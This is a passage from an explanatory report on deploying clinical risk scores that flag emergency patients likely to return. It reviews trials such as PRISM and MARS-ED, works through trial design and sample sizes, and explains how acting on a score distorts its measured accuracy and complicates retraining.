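But staff hardly used PRISM. They logged in 260 times, or about eight times per practice. Most practices printed a list, reviewed fewer than 0.5% of their patients over a few weeks to earn the payment, and stopped. Evans and colleagues found that only two practices were still using the score after submitting their reports. Practices didn't have to do these reviews until they had the software, so the trial tested the score and the paid reviews together.

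Such light use seems unlikely to have raised costs by £76 per registered patient. Multiplying each risk group's adjusted increase by its size shows that about 60% of the extra cost came from the four-fifths of patients with the lowest scores. Only about 6% came from the top 0.5%, the group that practices had most reason to review.

Time may explain part of the result. Every practice started without PRISM and got it later, when the patients were older. The researchers adjusted for season and trend, but they randomised only 11 groups of practices, and their model did not allow differences between practices to change over time. The very narrow confidence intervals therefore probably understate the uncertainty.

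Regression to the mean may also have affected the results for each risk group, because the researchers grouped patients by their scores at the start. In ordinary units, emergency admissions fell slightly in the two highest-risk groups and rose in the two lowest, as expected if everyone were moving towards the average. But on the log scale, the largest increases in the same data were in the highest-risk groups.

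Patients' own reports are inconclusive. Those who returned a questionnaire once PRISM was in place rated their physical health 1.5 points higher than earlier respondents, but they were slightly less satisfied with their care. An overall measure of quality of life did not change. The physical health scores are also odd, because patients at the highest risk of admission reported better physical health than those at the lowest.

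The trial is a good reason not to expect fewer admissions when staff are given a risk score and paid to review the highest-scoring patients. The evidence that PRISM itself caused more admissions is weaker.

Wales stopped its planned roll-out anyway. In *Emergency admission Predictive RIsk Stratification Models*, Kingston, Snooks and colleagues (2025) estimated that this saved £220 million a year, mostly from avoided days in hospital. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the trial's finding that total days in hospital did not rise.

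Their paper is the plan for PRISMATIC 2, a follow-up study of what happened when similar scores spread across England. It compares trends in about 205 areas that adopted them at different times, and counts deaths and days in intensive care as well as admissions. Nobody randomised the areas, so other changes could affect the comparison. The study was due to end in July 2025, but in mid-2026 PRIME Centre Wales' *Predictive RIsk Stratification Models* still listed the study's outputs as "to follow".

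### Scores shown to ED clinicians

The papers on return-visit models by Zhang, Juang, Fan and Hsu and their colleagues report how well each model predicts, but none reports a trial of whether patients do better when staff see the flag.

ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) describes an ED trial of a different kind of score, RISKINDEX, which uses machine learning to predict how patients are likely to fare. The score predicted well, with an AUC of 0.84, and did at least as well as clinicians' intuition. But it changed the treatment plan for only one of the 644 patients whose clinicians saw it. Admissions, length of stay and use of intensive care were similar whether or not clinicians saw the score, and clinicians who rated it thought it added little.

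The result is reassuring about needless admissions, at least for that score. It also shows that an accurate score may have almost no effect when doctors have just examined the patients and already know which ones are seriously ill. A return-visit flag at discharge could easily have as little effect. A follow-up call is more likely to make a difference, because the nurse learns how the patient is doing after leaving.

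### Why other programmes reduce readmissions

*Electronic Health Record Interventions to Reduce Risk of Hospital Readmissions* (Pattar, Ackroyd and colleagues, 2025) reports a much more encouraging figure, a 17% reduction in readmissions within 30 days. It covers 116 randomised trials of inpatient programmes that relied at least partly on electronic records.

That figure is a fall in odds across the 41 trials that reported the outcome (odds ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). If 14% of patients would normally be readmitted, the rate would drop to about 11.9%.

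The average also combines very different results. Pattar and colleagues give a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new setting would probably fall, of 0.34 to 2.06 for the odds ratio. If 14% of patients would otherwise be readmitted, that means a readmission rate between 5% and 25%. A hospital that introduces such a programme therefore has some reason to hope for fewer readmissions, but it can't predict the effect with much precision. The Camden result, an odds ratio of about 1.03 over six months, is well within this range.

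The programmes also did much more than show staff a score. Two-thirds of the 116 trials included telemonitoring, in which patients send readings such as weight or blood pressure from home, and a third dealt with heart failure. Such readings can give a nurse much more to act on than a 4% risk of return admission. If a heart failure patient suddenly gains weight, for example, the patient is probably retaining fluid, and the nurse can arrange a change of medicine that day.

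This difference helps reconcile the results. In Philadelphia, staff got a warning and a request to take more care, and nothing measurable changed. The Welsh practices got a list and a payment but few new services to offer the listed patients. Camden's patients got a lot of help, but many had problems, such as homelessness and addiction, that a few months of visits could not solve. Programmes seem to do best when they find a particular problem early and staff have a treatment for it. Even then, success is far from certain. Extending Kaiser's Transitions Program to lower-risk patients made no clear difference.

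### Deciding what the trial should compare

A return-visit flag combines a way of choosing patients with some extra help for them, and a trial can test either part. *Predictive RIsk Stratification Models* (Snooks, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reviewed earlier research on emergency admission scores and found three randomised trials that had used a score to choose patients for both groups. Those trials could test whether the extra care worked, but not whether the score was a good way to choose who got it.

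The example department could test both the calls and the score. On randomly chosen days, the nurse would telephone the ten patients with the highest scores. On other days, the nurse would telephone ten patients chosen by reading the records, and on the rest, nobody. If the two ways of choosing patients led to equally good results, and both did better than making no calls, the department should keep the calls and drop the score.

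### Running the score silently

The department should first run the score silently for a few months. The software scores every patient when a doctor asks to discharge them and stores the result where no clinician can see it. This tests the score on live data, while some blood results have not arrived and some notes are unfinished. It also shows how many flags to expect on a busy Monday.

Three months would produce about 900 hidden flags. If the score performs as expected, about 36 of them (4%) would be followed by a return admission, though chance alone could easily make it 24 or 48. This is enough data to notice if the score has failed badly, but not to tell a yield of 4% from one of 5%.

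The silent period is also the best time to compare the score with doctors' judgement, because doctors can't yet see the flag and be influenced by it. At each discharge, a doctor could estimate how likely the patient is to come back and need a bed. If the ten patients doctors rate most likely each day include as many who do so as the software's ten, the department can avoid the trouble of introducing the flag.

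### Randomising patients, shifts or hospitals

The department can randomise individual patients to phone calls after discharge, because a call to one patient hardly affects another. Software picks half of the flagged patients for a call, and the others get usual care. This is easy to defend when the nurse doesn't have time to call everyone.

*Structured, proactive care coordination versus usual care*, the protocol for a trial in patients with sepsis, describes a similar way to find participants. Every weekday, software lists hospital patients at high risk of either death or readmission within 30 days. An ED whose score predicts return admission or death could build its list the same way.

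Randomising patients works less well if doctors see the flag before discharge, because a doctor who has just seen a flag on one patient with abdominal pain may think differently about the next, whether or not that patient is flagged. The department could instead show flags on some shifts and hide them on others, in random order. The software would still calculate the hidden flags, so researchers could compare the same kinds of patient. A return counts towards the shift of the index visit, even if the patient comes back during a different one.

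If the flags are switched on and off at short intervals, a patient whom a doctor admits because of a flag on Monday night may still be in the bed on Wednesday, when the flags are hidden. The extra crowding then affects both groups, so comparing them hides it. Switching every two weeks and leaving the first few days of each period out of the crowding figures would reduce this problem.

Randomising whole hospitals is the best way to measure the flag's effect on beds, but it takes many hospitals. If all of them eventually want the flag, a stepped-wedge design lets each one have it. But the result then depends on separating the effect of the flag from the effect of time, as the Welsh trial shows.

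### Outcomes that count deaths and days in hospital

The trial should include every patient from the moment a doctor asks to discharge them, before anyone sees a flag. Otherwise, admitting more patients would improve the trial's result, just as it reduces the count of returns.

A good main outcome is the number of days each patient spends alive and out of hospital in the 30 days after arriving:

days alive and out of hospital = 30 − days in hospital − days lost to death

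Days in hospital include time in the ED and under observation. If the woman with abdominal pain is admitted on Monday for two nights and then stays well, she scores 28. If she instead goes home, comes back on Wednesday and spends five days in hospital, she scores 25. A patient who goes home and dies three days after arriving scores 3. A count of return admissions would treat the first and third cases as equal successes.

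The department should still report deaths separately, because one early death subtracts as many days as five or six ordinary return admissions, and a few deaths could swing the result by chance. Only ten of the 116 trials that Pattar and colleagues gathered reported a combined figure for readmission and death. The department should also decide before the trial starts to compare average days in ordinary units rather than logarithms, to avoid a dispute afterwards.

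### Balancing measures

A balancing measure is an outcome that a department tracks to catch harm caused by improving another outcome. These would suit a return-visit flag:

| Balancing measure | Harm it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Admissions after a doctor has asked for a discharge | Doctors admit patients because of the flag |
| Hours that admitted patients wait for a ward bed | Extra admissions crowd the ED |
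| Time from arrival to seeing a doctor | Work on flagged patients delays new ones |
| Return admissions among unflagged patients | A missing flag reassures staff too much |
| Returns on days four to seven | Staff put returns off until after 72 hours |

Some harms would show up long before any benefit. The example department has about 300 flags a month, so if it hid half of them, about 150 patients would have a visible flag. If doctors admitted a fifth of those patients because of the flag, that would be 30 extra admissions in the first month, enough to notice without a statistical test. The department should agree in advance on how many extra admissions would make it stop. False reassurance, which might add only a few return admissions a year, would be much harder to detect.

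### How many patients the trial needs

Return admissions are so rare that a trial of their rate has to be very large. The usual formula for the number of patients in each group is:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the rates without and with the flag. The factor of 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a fall from 0.8% to 0.6%, the trial needs 7.85 × 0.0139 ÷ 0.000004, or about 27,000 patients per group. The example department would see that many in 13 months.

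A fall that large is not realistic. It would mean preventing a quarter of all return admissions, but the flag identifies only 37% of them, so staff would have to prevent two-thirds of the return admissions among flagged patients. Few programmes achieve that. The next table uses the example department's rates and more modest effects to compare a trial that includes everyone with one that randomises only flagged patients.

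| Share of flagged return admissions prevented | Total patients, if everyone takes part | Time needed | Total patients, if only flagged patients take part | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.9 million | 57 years | 72,000 | 20 years |
| 25% | 445,000 | 9 years | 10,600 | 3 years |
| 50% | 106,000 | 2 years | 2,300 | 8 months |

Randomising only flagged patients is far more efficient because it leaves out the thousands of unflagged patients, whose care the flag isn't meant to change. But this design can't detect harm to the patients it leaves out, so it is better suited to testing phone calls than to testing a flag that doctors see.

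The effects in the table are averages over all flagged patients, including those who never answer the phone. If the nurse reaches only half of them, the average effect is half as large and the trial needs about four times as many patients.

Randomising groups increases the numbers further, because patients at the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes. The multiplier is:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

In this formula, m is the number of patients in each group and ρ (rho) measures how alike patients in the same group are. If hospitals' true rates of return admission typically differ from the average by 0.2 percentage points, ρ is about 0.0005. With 50,000 patients per hospital, even this small ρ gives a multiplier of 26. Even the optimistic trial would then need about 700,000 patients in each arm, or 15 hospitals with the flag and 15 without. Adjusting for each hospital's rate in earlier years would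 reduce that number. Rates should vary much less between weeks at the same hospital than between hospitals. If ρ were a tenth as large, randomising by week would increase the number of patients needed by only about 5%.

A single department can therefore find out fairly quickly whether its flag changes what staff do and whether it leads doctors to admit more people. It will probably need partners to learn whether the flag prevents return admissions. Ten departments of the same size, using the same score and phone calls, would gather the 10,600 flagged patients in about three and a half months.

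## After launch: feedback loops, monitoring and retraining

A department that keeps its flag will want to check periodically that the score still works, and retrain it if it doesn't. Both jobs get harder once staff act on the score. Unlike the old records, which showed what happened to patients under usual care, the new ones come from patients whose care the flag had changed, and nobody can observe how those patients would have fared without it.

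### Predictions that change their own outcomes

A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome it was meant to predict. The term comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020). A return-visit score can be performative because a nurse may phone a patient in response to it, and the call can change whether the patient returns.

Developers usually look for the model with the smallest average error on a fixed set of past patients. Perdomo and colleagues let the set of patients depend on the model:

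PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θ)

θ stands for the model's settings, Z for one patient's record and outcome, and ℓ for the size of the model's error on that patient. D(θ) is the mix of records and outcomes that results when staff use the model. The performative risk, PR, is therefore the model's average error on patients after staff have acted on its predictions.

"Risk" in this formula means prediction error, not danger to patients, so a model can have a low performative risk while patients do badly. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the formula with a coin whose bias shifts towards whatever the model predicts. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time when the model predicts 50%, and each extra percentage point in the prediction raises that rate by a fifth of a point, then a prediction of 75% is exactly right. A prediction of 83% is too high, since the coin then lands heads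 only 77% of the time, but its average squared error is slightly smaller because the coin has become easier to predict. Choosing models by accuracy alone can therefore favour one that makes outcomes more predictable.

In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) contrast two ways a medical prediction can change the outcome it predicts. A high readmission score can prove wrong because it prompts help that prevents the readmission. But when a patient has a high predicted risk of death, doctors may withdraw treatment that would have saved them, and so make the prediction come true.

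A return-visit flag could prevent a return or cause one. A nurse might phone a flagged man, find that he has misunderstood how to take his antibiotic, and save him a second visit. If staff instead read the flag as a complaint about him and hurry him out, he may return two days later with a worse infection.

### Why the AUC can fall when the flag works

Suppose 1,000 patients go home. A tenth of them have a 12% risk of an early return and the rest have a 3% risk, so 39 return (12 + 27). The score separates the two groups perfectly, and the department flags the 100 at higher risk. For a score with only two values, the AUC is simple to calculate:

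AUC = (1 + sensitivity − false-positive rate) ÷ 2

The flag marks 12 of the 39 patients who return (31%) and 88 of the 961 who don't (9.2%), which gives an AUC of 0.61.

If calls then lower the flagged group's risk from 12% to 8%, 35 patients return and the AUC falls to 0.57, because the two groups' risks are now closer. If the flag instead leads to worse care and raises the group's risk to 16%, 43 patients return and the AUC rises to 0.64.

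In the third row of the table, the department instead used to phone everyone, which kept the two groups' risks at 8% and 2%. To save time, it now phones only flagged patients, and the unflagged group's risk goes back up to 3%.

| Change at launch | Returns before | Returns after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients start to get calls, which help | 3.9% | 3.5% | 0.61 | 0.57 |
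| Flagged patients get worse care | 3.9% | 4.3% | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Unflagged patients lose calls that had helped | 2.6% | 3.5% | 0.61 | 0.57 |

The first and third rows show the same fall in AUC, although the first launch helped patients and the third harmed them. A manager who looked only at the AUC could not tell these two apart, and would probably prefer the launch in the second row.

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* also finds the AUC misleading for comparing deployed models when feedback loops exist, and recommends the false-positive rate as a more reliable way to detect these loops. But that rate doesn't show whether patients benefited. In the example, it rises from 9.2% to 9.5% when the calls help, because each prevented return makes a correct flag look like a mistake. It falls to 8.8% when the flag harms patients.

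Acting on a model's alerts can greatly distort its measured performance. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated alerts that led clinicians to prevent some of the predicted outcomes, while the model's true ability to predict stayed the same. When the share of patients who got the preventive treatment rose by 16 percentage points, the measured sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and the positive predictive value by about 65%. A hospital that accepted these figures as accurate might well abandon a model that was helping its patients.

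### Harmful scores that look accurate

The opposite mistake is to keep a harmful score because it predicts well. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues work out when this can happen in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025). They imagine a cancer centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying patients because of its side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and treats only patients with a good outlook, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The patients who would have benefited lose the treatment and die sooner, the gap in survival between the groups widens, and the model continues to discriminate well.

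Their formal version is deliberately simple. Doctors either give a treatment or don't, the outcome either happens or doesn't, and the score depends on one yes-or-no fact about the patient. Doctors treat patients whose score is above a threshold. van Amsterdam and colleagues call a score with its threshold self-fulfilling if the AUC after launch is at least as high as before. They call it harmful if some group of patients has worse outcomes than under the old policy. They also assume that:

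- before launch, doctors treated either everyone or no one;
- after launch, they treat one group and not the other;
- the mix of patients stays the same.

Under these assumptions, they prove that some scores are both harmful and self-fulfilling. Accuracy on past data does not rule out this harm, because the harm depends on what the treatment does and which patients gain or lose it. In their simulations, such scores appeared without extreme treatment effects, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

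One of their results applies to a return flag, where the outcome is bad and the extra attention goes to patients at high risk. If the attention helps both groups, the AUC must fall after launch, whether the department used to phone no one or everyone. The first and third rows of the table are examples. So if the assumptions hold, a rise in the AUC would be a warning that the attention is harming patients. In a real department they hold only roughly, because doctors already gave some patients extra attention before the flag and the mix of patients changes every winter.

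Before launch, the example score is perfectly calibrated, since 12% of the patients it rates at 12% come back. After the calls begin, only 8% do, so the score is no longer calibrated. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a score that was well calibrated before launch stays so afterwards only if it has not changed outcomes in any group, either because treatment stayed the same or because the change in treatment made no difference.

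That conclusion is less secure outside their setting. A score built on many facts gives the same number to very different people, so calls could help some patients rated at 12% and harm others, leaving their average return rate unchanged. Sicker patients could also start arriving just as the calls begin to work, which could hide the effect. Good calibration after launch is a reason to ask whether the flag is having any effect, but it doesn't prove that the flag has none.

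### Retraining on patients the flag has helped

Suppose the score's AUC has fallen to 0.57, so the department retrains the score on the past year's records. The department flags anyone with a risk of 10% or more. In the new data, 8% of the flagged group came back, so the retrained score puts their risk at 8%. They are no longer flagged, so they stop getting the calls and their risk returns to 12%.

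The AUC recovers to 0.61, so the retraining looks successful to anyone watching that figure, but the department has just withdrawn help from the patients who needed it. If it retrains the model again a year later, the group scores 12% and regains the flag. Its return rate then drops back to 8% and the cycle repeats, so the patients get help every other year.

Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model. They prove that repeated retraining approaches a stable model if the measure of error is smooth and strongly convex and a small change in the model causes a small enough change in outcomes. A flag with a sharp threshold at 10% breaks the second condition, because a patient whose score moves from 10.1% to 9.9% no longer gets a call.

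If the nurse instead gave help in proportion to the score, the score could settle over repeated retraining. Suppose the help lowers the group's risk by a third of the score. A score of 12% then lowers the risk by four points, from 12% to 8%. After retraining, a score of 8% leaves the risk at 9.3%, and further rounds approach 9%, where the score matches the risk. But the patients were better off at the start, when the higher score brought them more help and lowered their risk to 8%. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) makes the same objection to stability as a goal. In its example, someone with a 50% risk untreated and a 10% risk treated might end up with a stable score of 30% and a milder treatment than they need.

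### Scotland's SPARRA score

Scotland has had to deal with this problem in SPARRA (Scottish Patients At Risk of Re-admission and Admission), a score it has used since 2006. Like PRISM in Wales, SPARRA estimates the chance of an emergency admission in the next 12 months. The health service recalculates the third version every month for almost everyone in the country, and family doctors can look up their patients' scores.

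Liley, Bohner and colleagues, in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, built a fourth version from the records of about 4.8 million people between 2013 and 2018. It raised the AUC from 0.781 to 0.799. When each version was used to pick the 50,000 people at highest risk, the new version's group included about 4,000 more people who went on to have an emergency admission or die.

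During those years, however, doctors could see the third version and act on it. If they followed up more closely with people who had a particular risk factor, and this worked, the factor would look less dangerous in the new data. The fourth version therefore estimates people's risk when doctors have the third version to guide them. Replacing the third version with the fourth would remove that guidance and leave some people with scores that were too low. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) and later papers call this naive updating.

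Liley and colleagues propose showing doctors whichever of the two scores is higher. In the example with 12% and 8%, the group would keep its 12% and its flag. In Scotland, predictions would be slightly less accurate, with an AUC of 0.795 instead of 0.799 and somewhat worse calibration. The rule protects against scores that are too low, but it also preserves the old score's overestimates. If Scotland applied the rule again with a fifth and a sixth version, scores could only move upwards.

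Nobody knows how much the third version had changed people's risk, because Scotland had no area without it to use as a comparison. The effect may have been small, given that general practices in Wales hardly looked at PRISM.

Liley and colleagues also offer some evidence that retraining is less urgent than many hospitals assume. A model trained on data up to May 2014 predicted admissions about as well in 2017 as in 2015, provided they recalculated everyone's score from up-to-date records. The third version ran for about ten years without retraining.

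St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto has tried to measure the retraining bias for CHARTwatch, an alert in daily use that warns staff when a patient on a medical ward may be about to get much worse. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts to estimate how often an alert led to care that prevented the bad outcome. They then simulated retraining with a range of such rates and judged 10% closest to what they had observed. The bias from any one retraining lowered the AUC by less than 2%, but it accumulated with each round. The risk is therefore smaller for a department that retrains once in several years than for one that retrains every month.

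### When the score's mistakes enter the data

A wrong prediction can also lead to the outcome it predicted, so that it looks correct in the records. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, study cases such as a model wrongly predicting that an intensive-care patient will die. Doctors switch to comfort care, the patient dies, and the record shows a correct prediction. The next model, trained on such records, learns to repeat the mistake. They exclude outcomes that a correct prediction helped to prevent, which they regard as a separate problem with different remedies.

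They simulated the worst case, in which every false alarm comes true, using about 31,000 intensive-care records and a new update each year. Several choices made a difference:

- A threshold with a false-positive rate of 9% gave better models in the long run than one with a rate of 19%, although the second had looked best at the start.
- At a false-positive rate of 20%, simple models lost much less accuracy than complex ones, which fitted the corrupted outcomes more closely.
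- On a separate set of income data, frequent updates did little extra damage if the researchers kept all the old records. They did much more if the researchers threw old records away as new ones arrived.

Running the score silently cannot reveal this problem, because a hidden prediction can't change anyone's care.

A return flag is unlikely to come near the worst case, but it could create some false returns. A nurse's call about fever and pain could worry a healthy patient enough to come back, and a cautious doctor might admit them. The example department's score wrongly flags 3,473 patients a year. If only 1% of them came back and were admitted because of the call, that would add 35 return admissions to the 144 among correctly flagged patients. Because return admissions are so rare, a small number of false ones can make up a large share of the positive cases used to train the next model.

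### Predictors that are clinicians' own orders

Some scores depend on what staff decide to do, as well as on how ill the patient is. In the return-admission model that Zhang and colleagues tested at a third ED, the leading predictors included orders for blood cultures, which test for bacteria in the blood, and for a consultation with a patient navigator, who helps patients arrange care after they leave. Doctors order blood cultures when they already suspect a serious infection and call a navigator when they doubt that the patient will manage alone, so the score partly reflects their existing suspicions.

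A model that uses navigator orders to predict return admissions can work well until staff respond to the flag. Suppose that in a normal year doctors order a navigator for 500 patients, and 40 of them (8%) have a return admission. After the launch, the department extends the service to 2,000 more patients, whose risk is 2%, which adds another 40 return admissions. The average risk among patients with an order is now 3.2% instead of 8%, although nobody's health has changed. The old model still gives the order the same weight, so it overestimates the risk of the 2,000 new patients and may flag many of them.

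Retraining can then overcorrect. If the navigators do prevent returns, their patients will look safer in the new data, and a model trained on that data may treat the order as a sign of low risk. The model could then stop flagging a patient because a worried doctor asked for help.

The feedback loop can be worse if the software recalculates the score while the patient is still in the ED. If staff order a navigator because of the flag, the order then raises the score further. A doctor might read the higher score as new evidence of illness when it only reflects the staff's response to the first score.

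The department can prevent this by storing the inputs when it first calculates the score and ignoring anything staff order afterwards. It could also leave out orders and use test results and vital signs, though these depend on staff decisions too, since a patient has a blood result only if somebody asked for the test. Leaving out orders will probably make the score slightly less accurate, but may still be the better choice because the score would mean the same thing next year.

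### How Duke monitored a readmission score

*Implementation and Continuous Monitoring* (Gallagher, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) describes in unusual detail how Duke University's health system monitored a risk score for two years, before it introduced the worklist for ED case managers described earlier. The paper covers 112,409 patients who left three hospitals in 2018 and 2019. The score predicts readmission within 30 days of a hospital stay, not return to the ED. Duke got it ready-made from Epic, its record-system supplier, and it updates every four hours during a stay.

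Duke's case managers and clinicians thought they could give extra help to a quarter of discharged patients, so Duke labelled the top quarter of scores "high risk". Every three months, a group of doctors, case managers, managers and statisticians checked whether the threshold still marked a quarter of patients, how well the score predicted returns, and what staff had done. The thresholds never needed to change. The AUC was between 0.716 and 0.760 at the three hospitals and varied by less than 7% over time. Of the high-risk patients, 22% to 25% came back.

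This is good evidence that the software kept working, but weak evidence about whether patients benefited. The readmission rate stayed at 10% to 12% for the two years, but the score had been running since November 2017, so there was no earlier period to compare it with and no group of patients without the score. Duke recorded the extra help only for general medicine. The steady AUC could mean that the help worked equally well all along, or that it made no difference.

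Gallagher and colleagues also judged the score by the highest value each patient reached during the stay. A case manager on the second day can't know whether the highest value is still to come, so the published figures may be somewhat better than the score's performance when staff had to decide. They also mention a predictor based on whether anyone had ordered a heart tracing. Nearly every patient admitted at Duke has one, so this predictor probably adds very little to the model there.

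An ED that copied the quarterly review would have much noisier figures. The example department has about 97 return admissions in three months. With a true AUC of 0.75, the quarterly figure could range from about 0.69 to 0.81 by chance. A fall of 0.04, like the one in the example where the calls worked, would be too small to distinguish from chance variation. Counting flags is more useful over short periods. The department expects about 70 a week, and a week with more than 95 probably means that an input has broken or that staff have changed what they order.

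### What regulators ask for

US and European guidance, which van Amsterdam and colleagues reviewed in early 2025, has also concentrated on whether a model still predicts well. The US Food and Drug Administration's guiding principles covered a product's whole life. A developer could describe certain future updates in a "predetermined change control plan" when first seeking approval, and then make them without a new approval each time. The principles called for monitoring after launch, mostly of predictive performance. The European Medicines Agency's paper on AI in the life cycle of medicines likewise recommended planned monitoring of performance alone. A hospital that followed this advice exactly could keep a harmful flag whose AUC was rising, or update a useful one until it stopped flagging the patients it had helped. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* had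 already called an earlier American proposal for such updates potentially seriously flawed for this reason. These documents are guidance and may since have changed, so a department should ask its regulator which legal duties apply to its own flag before launch and before each retraining.

### Recording what staff did

The easiest remedy is to keep good records. For each patient, the department should store the score, the model version, the inputs it used, whether anyone saw the flag, and what they did about it. If a nurse needs ten seconds to record the response to each flag, 3,617 flags a year would take about ten hours. *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, a summary from the University of Michigan, reports that acting on one model can also worsen the performance of others, which is another reason to track which patients a prediction has affected. If calls to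 patients flagged as likely to return also prevent some cases of sepsis, the hospital's sepsis score will seem to have become less accurate.

A record of the calls is not enough to show how patients would have fared without them. Nurses phone the patients who worry them, so the calls can look like a cause of returns, as with Kaiser's hand-picked patients. Retraining the model with "nurse phoned" as an extra input and then setting it to "no" for everyone may therefore give misleading scores. Ansari and colleagues point out that adding such an input can make the problem worse.

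They propose estimating the treatment's effect separately and using it to correct the figures. For the positive predictive value, the correction is:

corrected value = event rate among flagged patients − (effect of the flag on the overall event rate ÷ share of patients flagged)

In the example, 8% of flagged patients return, the flag lowers the overall rate by 0.4 percentage points, and the department flags 10% of its patients. The corrected value is 8% + (0.4% ÷ 0.1), or 12%, which is what the score predicted. In Ansari and colleagues' simulations, this method came close to the true figures.

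The department's most important question is how much its calls help, but the 0.4 that measures this is hard to estimate. Ordinary records are enough only if they contain everything that influenced both the nurse's choice of whom to phone and the patient's outcome, and nobody can check whether they do. The correction also assumes that the flag changes care only for flagged patients, so it gives the wrong answer if doctors become less careful with patients who have no flag.

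### Leaving flagged patients out of the data

Another remedy is to retrain without the patients whose outcomes the flag may have changed. In the simulation by Adam and colleagues, dropping everyone the model had flagged worked better than several more sophisticated methods, which were poor at identifying the corrupted outcomes. Colacci and colleagues dropped only the flagged patients who did not have the bad outcome, since an alert might have prevented it, and found that this may help.

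Both versions have drawbacks. In the example department, dropping every flagged patient removes 144 of the 390 return admissions each year, so the new model has to learn about high-risk patients from old records or from those the old model missed. Dropping only the flagged patients who did well makes the return rate look too high. Of the 100 flagged patients in the earlier example, the eight who return stay in the data and the other 92 are removed, so the group's return rate appears to be 100%. A real model uses many other facts, so its estimates would not reach 100%, but they could still be much too high. The method is safer for a ranked list than for a score that doctors read as a probability.

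### Holdout groups

A holdout group avoids the problem. The department chooses some patients at random, and staff care for them without using the score, so their outcomes still show what happens under usual care. In the example, held-out patients in the higher-risk group would still return at a rate of 12%, and a model trained on them would continue to flag the right people. Flagged patients whom the nurse couldn't reach by phone can't replace a randomly chosen group, because people who don't answer may differ from those who do.

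Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues compare three policies: never updating, updating naively, and updating from a holdout group. Without updates, a score slowly goes out of date. Naive updates underestimate the risk of patients the score helped. Members of a holdout group may be harmed by going without the score, but that harm stays within the group, while a biased score affects everyone. They prove that, if patients' risks drift over time and a more accurate score prevents more harm, the total harm with a well-chosen holdout group grows in proportion to N^(2/3), where N is the number of patients. With eight times as many patients, the total harm is only four times as high, compared with eight times as high under a policy that leaves a lasting bias in the score.

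Their main example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. They estimate that the best group size for 400,000 pregnancies over five years is about 10,300 women, or 2.6%, using artificial data designed to resemble the real records. They advise erring on the large side, because a group that is too small can produce a poor score for everybody else.

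The same share would be far too small for one ED. Over five years, the example department would hold out about 6,400 of its 250,000 patients and see only 50 return admissions among them. Even a 10% holdout group would yield 39 a year, so the department would need 13 years to match the 508 that Zhang and colleagues had at the EDs where they built their model. Ten such departments could reach that number in about 16 months if they pooled their 10% holdout groups.

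The ethical objection is that the hospital randomly chooses some patients to go without a call that might have helped them. Ansari and colleagues describe this practice as a perpetual or recurring randomised trial, and think it becomes harder to defend once a score is part of standard care. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) examines the practice under four principles of medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting patients' choices, and justice.

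How much the holdout group loses depends on how well the calls work. If they prevent a quarter of return admissions among flagged patients, or 36 a year in the example department, a 10% holdout group would have about four admissions a year that a call would have prevented. The department should be open with patients about this loss. The group loses nothing if the calls don't work, and having a holdout group may be the only way to find out whether they do. As in a trial of the calls, a lottery is easier to defend when the nurse can't phone everyone anyway.

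Held-out patients must still get everything they would have received without the score, including a call if a nurse who hasn't seen the score is worried about them. A department should also exclude from the holdout group anyone who would clearly be in danger without the flag, and accept that the group then provides no information about such patients.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

A department can also set up an automatic alarm. One common method, the cumulative sum, adds up the differences between predicted and actual outcomes as patients come through, and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. A flag that works can set off this alarm by preventing admissions that the score predicted. If the score predicts 144 return admissions a year among flagged patients and the calls prevent 36 of them, the total drifts by 36 a year, and staff may eventually conclude wrongly that the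 model is broken. Feng and colleagues have designed versions that account for treatment, but according to Ansari and colleagues, simulations suggest that one of them becomes less effective as clinicians trust the model more. These tests also detect changes in performance without measuring their size.

An alarm should prompt someone to investigate the cause before anyone retrains the score. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) warn that updating a clinical model can introduce new risks, even though it is necessary when the model's data go stale. The department could run the retrained score silently beside the old one for a month and read the records of patients who would lose their flag. If the nurse had helped many of them, the new score has probably learned to rate such patients as low risk because the nurse's help kept earlier ones from returning.

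Some problems, such as a broken data feed or a jump in one of the trial's balancing measures, justify switching the flag off the same day. A flag that just doesn't help is harder to stop, because no obvious failure prompts a decision. A single department with a small holdout group may wait many years for clear evidence of whether the flag helps, while its nurse keeps making the calls. The department could set an expiry date, perhaps two years after launch, when the flag is switched off unless someone makes the case for renewing it.

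## What other deployed clinical scores show about proxy targets

Return-visit flags have almost no track record. But hospitals and insurers have relied on other clinical scores for years, long enough for outsiders to work out what some of them measured. Three of these scores had problems with their targets. Several others, which warn staff when a hospital patient is getting worse, have been associated with fewer deaths.

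### Health cost in place of need

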